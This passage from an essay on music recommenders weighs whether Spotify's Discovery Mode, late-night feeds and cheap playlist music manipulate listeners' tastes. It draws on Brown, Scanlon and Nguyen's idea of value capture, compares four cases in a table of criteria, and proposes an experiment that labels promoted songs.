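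The danger is that people misread recommendations as evidence about themselves. Brown imagines a progressive Muslim woman who sees a lot of conservative religious content, infers that her own behaviour must resemble a conservative's, and begins to avoid her relatives, when the system had actually chosen the content based on her neighbourhood. Discovery Mode could mislead someone in a similar way. A listener who finds a singer near the top of a mix "made for" her may think this reflects her taste, when the singer's label had accepted a lower royalty in return for promotion. She would then be mistaken about herself even if she enjoyed the song.

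Brown proposes giving users more control and explaining what the system means by "similar" users. But more control can leave less room for surprise. If House had chosen everything in advance, she might never have asked for the playlist that made her think. Brown suggests that a service could tell users which groups they resemble and ask whether they want more of the same, so that they could have both control and surprise.

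### Judging for oneself

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, whom Susser and colleagues quote, wanted to choose the pictures for his own walls even if an art expert would have chosen better ones. C. Thi Nguyen offers a possible explanation in *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement* (2020), where he compares appreciating art to playing a game. Someone doing a crossword tries to get the right answers but doesn't look them up, because she values working them out. Similarly, people try to judge a record correctly, but much of the value is in the listening, comparing and thinking that lead to the judgement.

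On this view, a recommender does no harm by finding someone a record, because she still has to decide what she thinks of it. She loses something if she stops forming opinions because the next track is about to start and the service will treat a skip or no response as her opinion. Her playlists might then be better than any she could have made, but she would still be missing part of what makes music worth caring about.

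Nguyen describes another loss, called value capture. It happens when someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simpler version of them, usually a number, and starts to be guided by that version instead. A man who takes up walking for his health may end up caring mainly about his step count. A music fan might play one band all autumn to rank among its top listeners in Spotify Wrapped. The same can happen in a company, where a team that wants to help people find music they love, and measures this by hours played, may gradually come to care about the hours.

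Nguyen's argument doesn't apply to everyone. Someone who needs something quiet to fall asleep to doesn't want to judge it, and loses little by letting Spotify choose. The students who discussed Wrapped in Annabell and Rasmussen's workshops both enjoyed and criticized it, so numbers don't always replace people's own values. Nobody has measured how often recommenders cause either kind of loss.

### The four cases compared

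The table applies the criteria to the four cases, assuming for the cheap playlist music that Pelly's account is right except where Spotify disputes it.

| Criterion | Radio DJ | Late-night feed | Discovery Mode | Cheap playlist music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the influence hidden? | Hardly | Yes | In dispute: public help pages describe it, but few listeners read them | Yes |
| Does it exploit a weakness? | Perhaps the effect of repetition | Yes, tiredness | More trust than weakness | Inattention |
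| Is it indifferent to reasons? | No | Yes | Yes: a discount is no reason to like a song | Yes |
| Is there an incentive? | Little | Yes, more viewing | Yes, the commission | Yes, a better margin |
| Is there intent? | Yes, to share the music | Unclear | Yes, to promote songs | In dispute |
| Does it harm the person? | No | Yes, lost sleep | Unknown | Probably little if she only wants background sound |
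| Does she want to have the taste? | Usually | Not at two in the morning | Depends on the song | Often she has no view |
| Has she adapted to a lack of choice? | No | No | Unlikely | Possibly, if she relies on such playlists |
| Would she endorse it, knowing the history? | Yes | Probably not | Some would feel misled | Some wouldn't care |
| Would she have accepted the method beforehand? | Yes, if she chose to tune in | No | Perhaps, with a label | Perhaps, with a label |
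| Does it depart from natural drift? | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Does it mislead her about herself? | No | Possibly | Possibly | Unlikely |
| Does it discourage her own judgement? | No, he invites it | Yes | Not by itself | Yes, but she may not want to judge |

The DJ and the feed both change people's tastes a great deal, so comparing those changes with natural drift doesn't distinguish the two. Asking people about the method beforehand can distinguish them, without relying on the new taste to justify the change or having to settle whether software has intentions. This makes it the most useful of these criteria for judging changes in taste, although a company would still have to ask honestly and act on the answer.

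The two Spotify cases are different because the complaint doesn't depend on a change in taste. If Spotify presents a recommendation as personal when a discount helped to decide it, the listener has reason to complain even if she skips the song and forgets it. Capolongo's lawsuit and Pelly's reporting are therefore better evidence of undisclosed commercial influence on what people hear than of manipulated taste.

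Spotify could test how much the lack of a label matters by marking Discovery Mode songs as promoted for a random half of listeners. If those listeners skipped the songs much more often than the other half did, the unmarked songs must have been benefiting from listeners' belief that the choice was personal. If the label made no difference, Spotify would have little to lose by using it everywhere.
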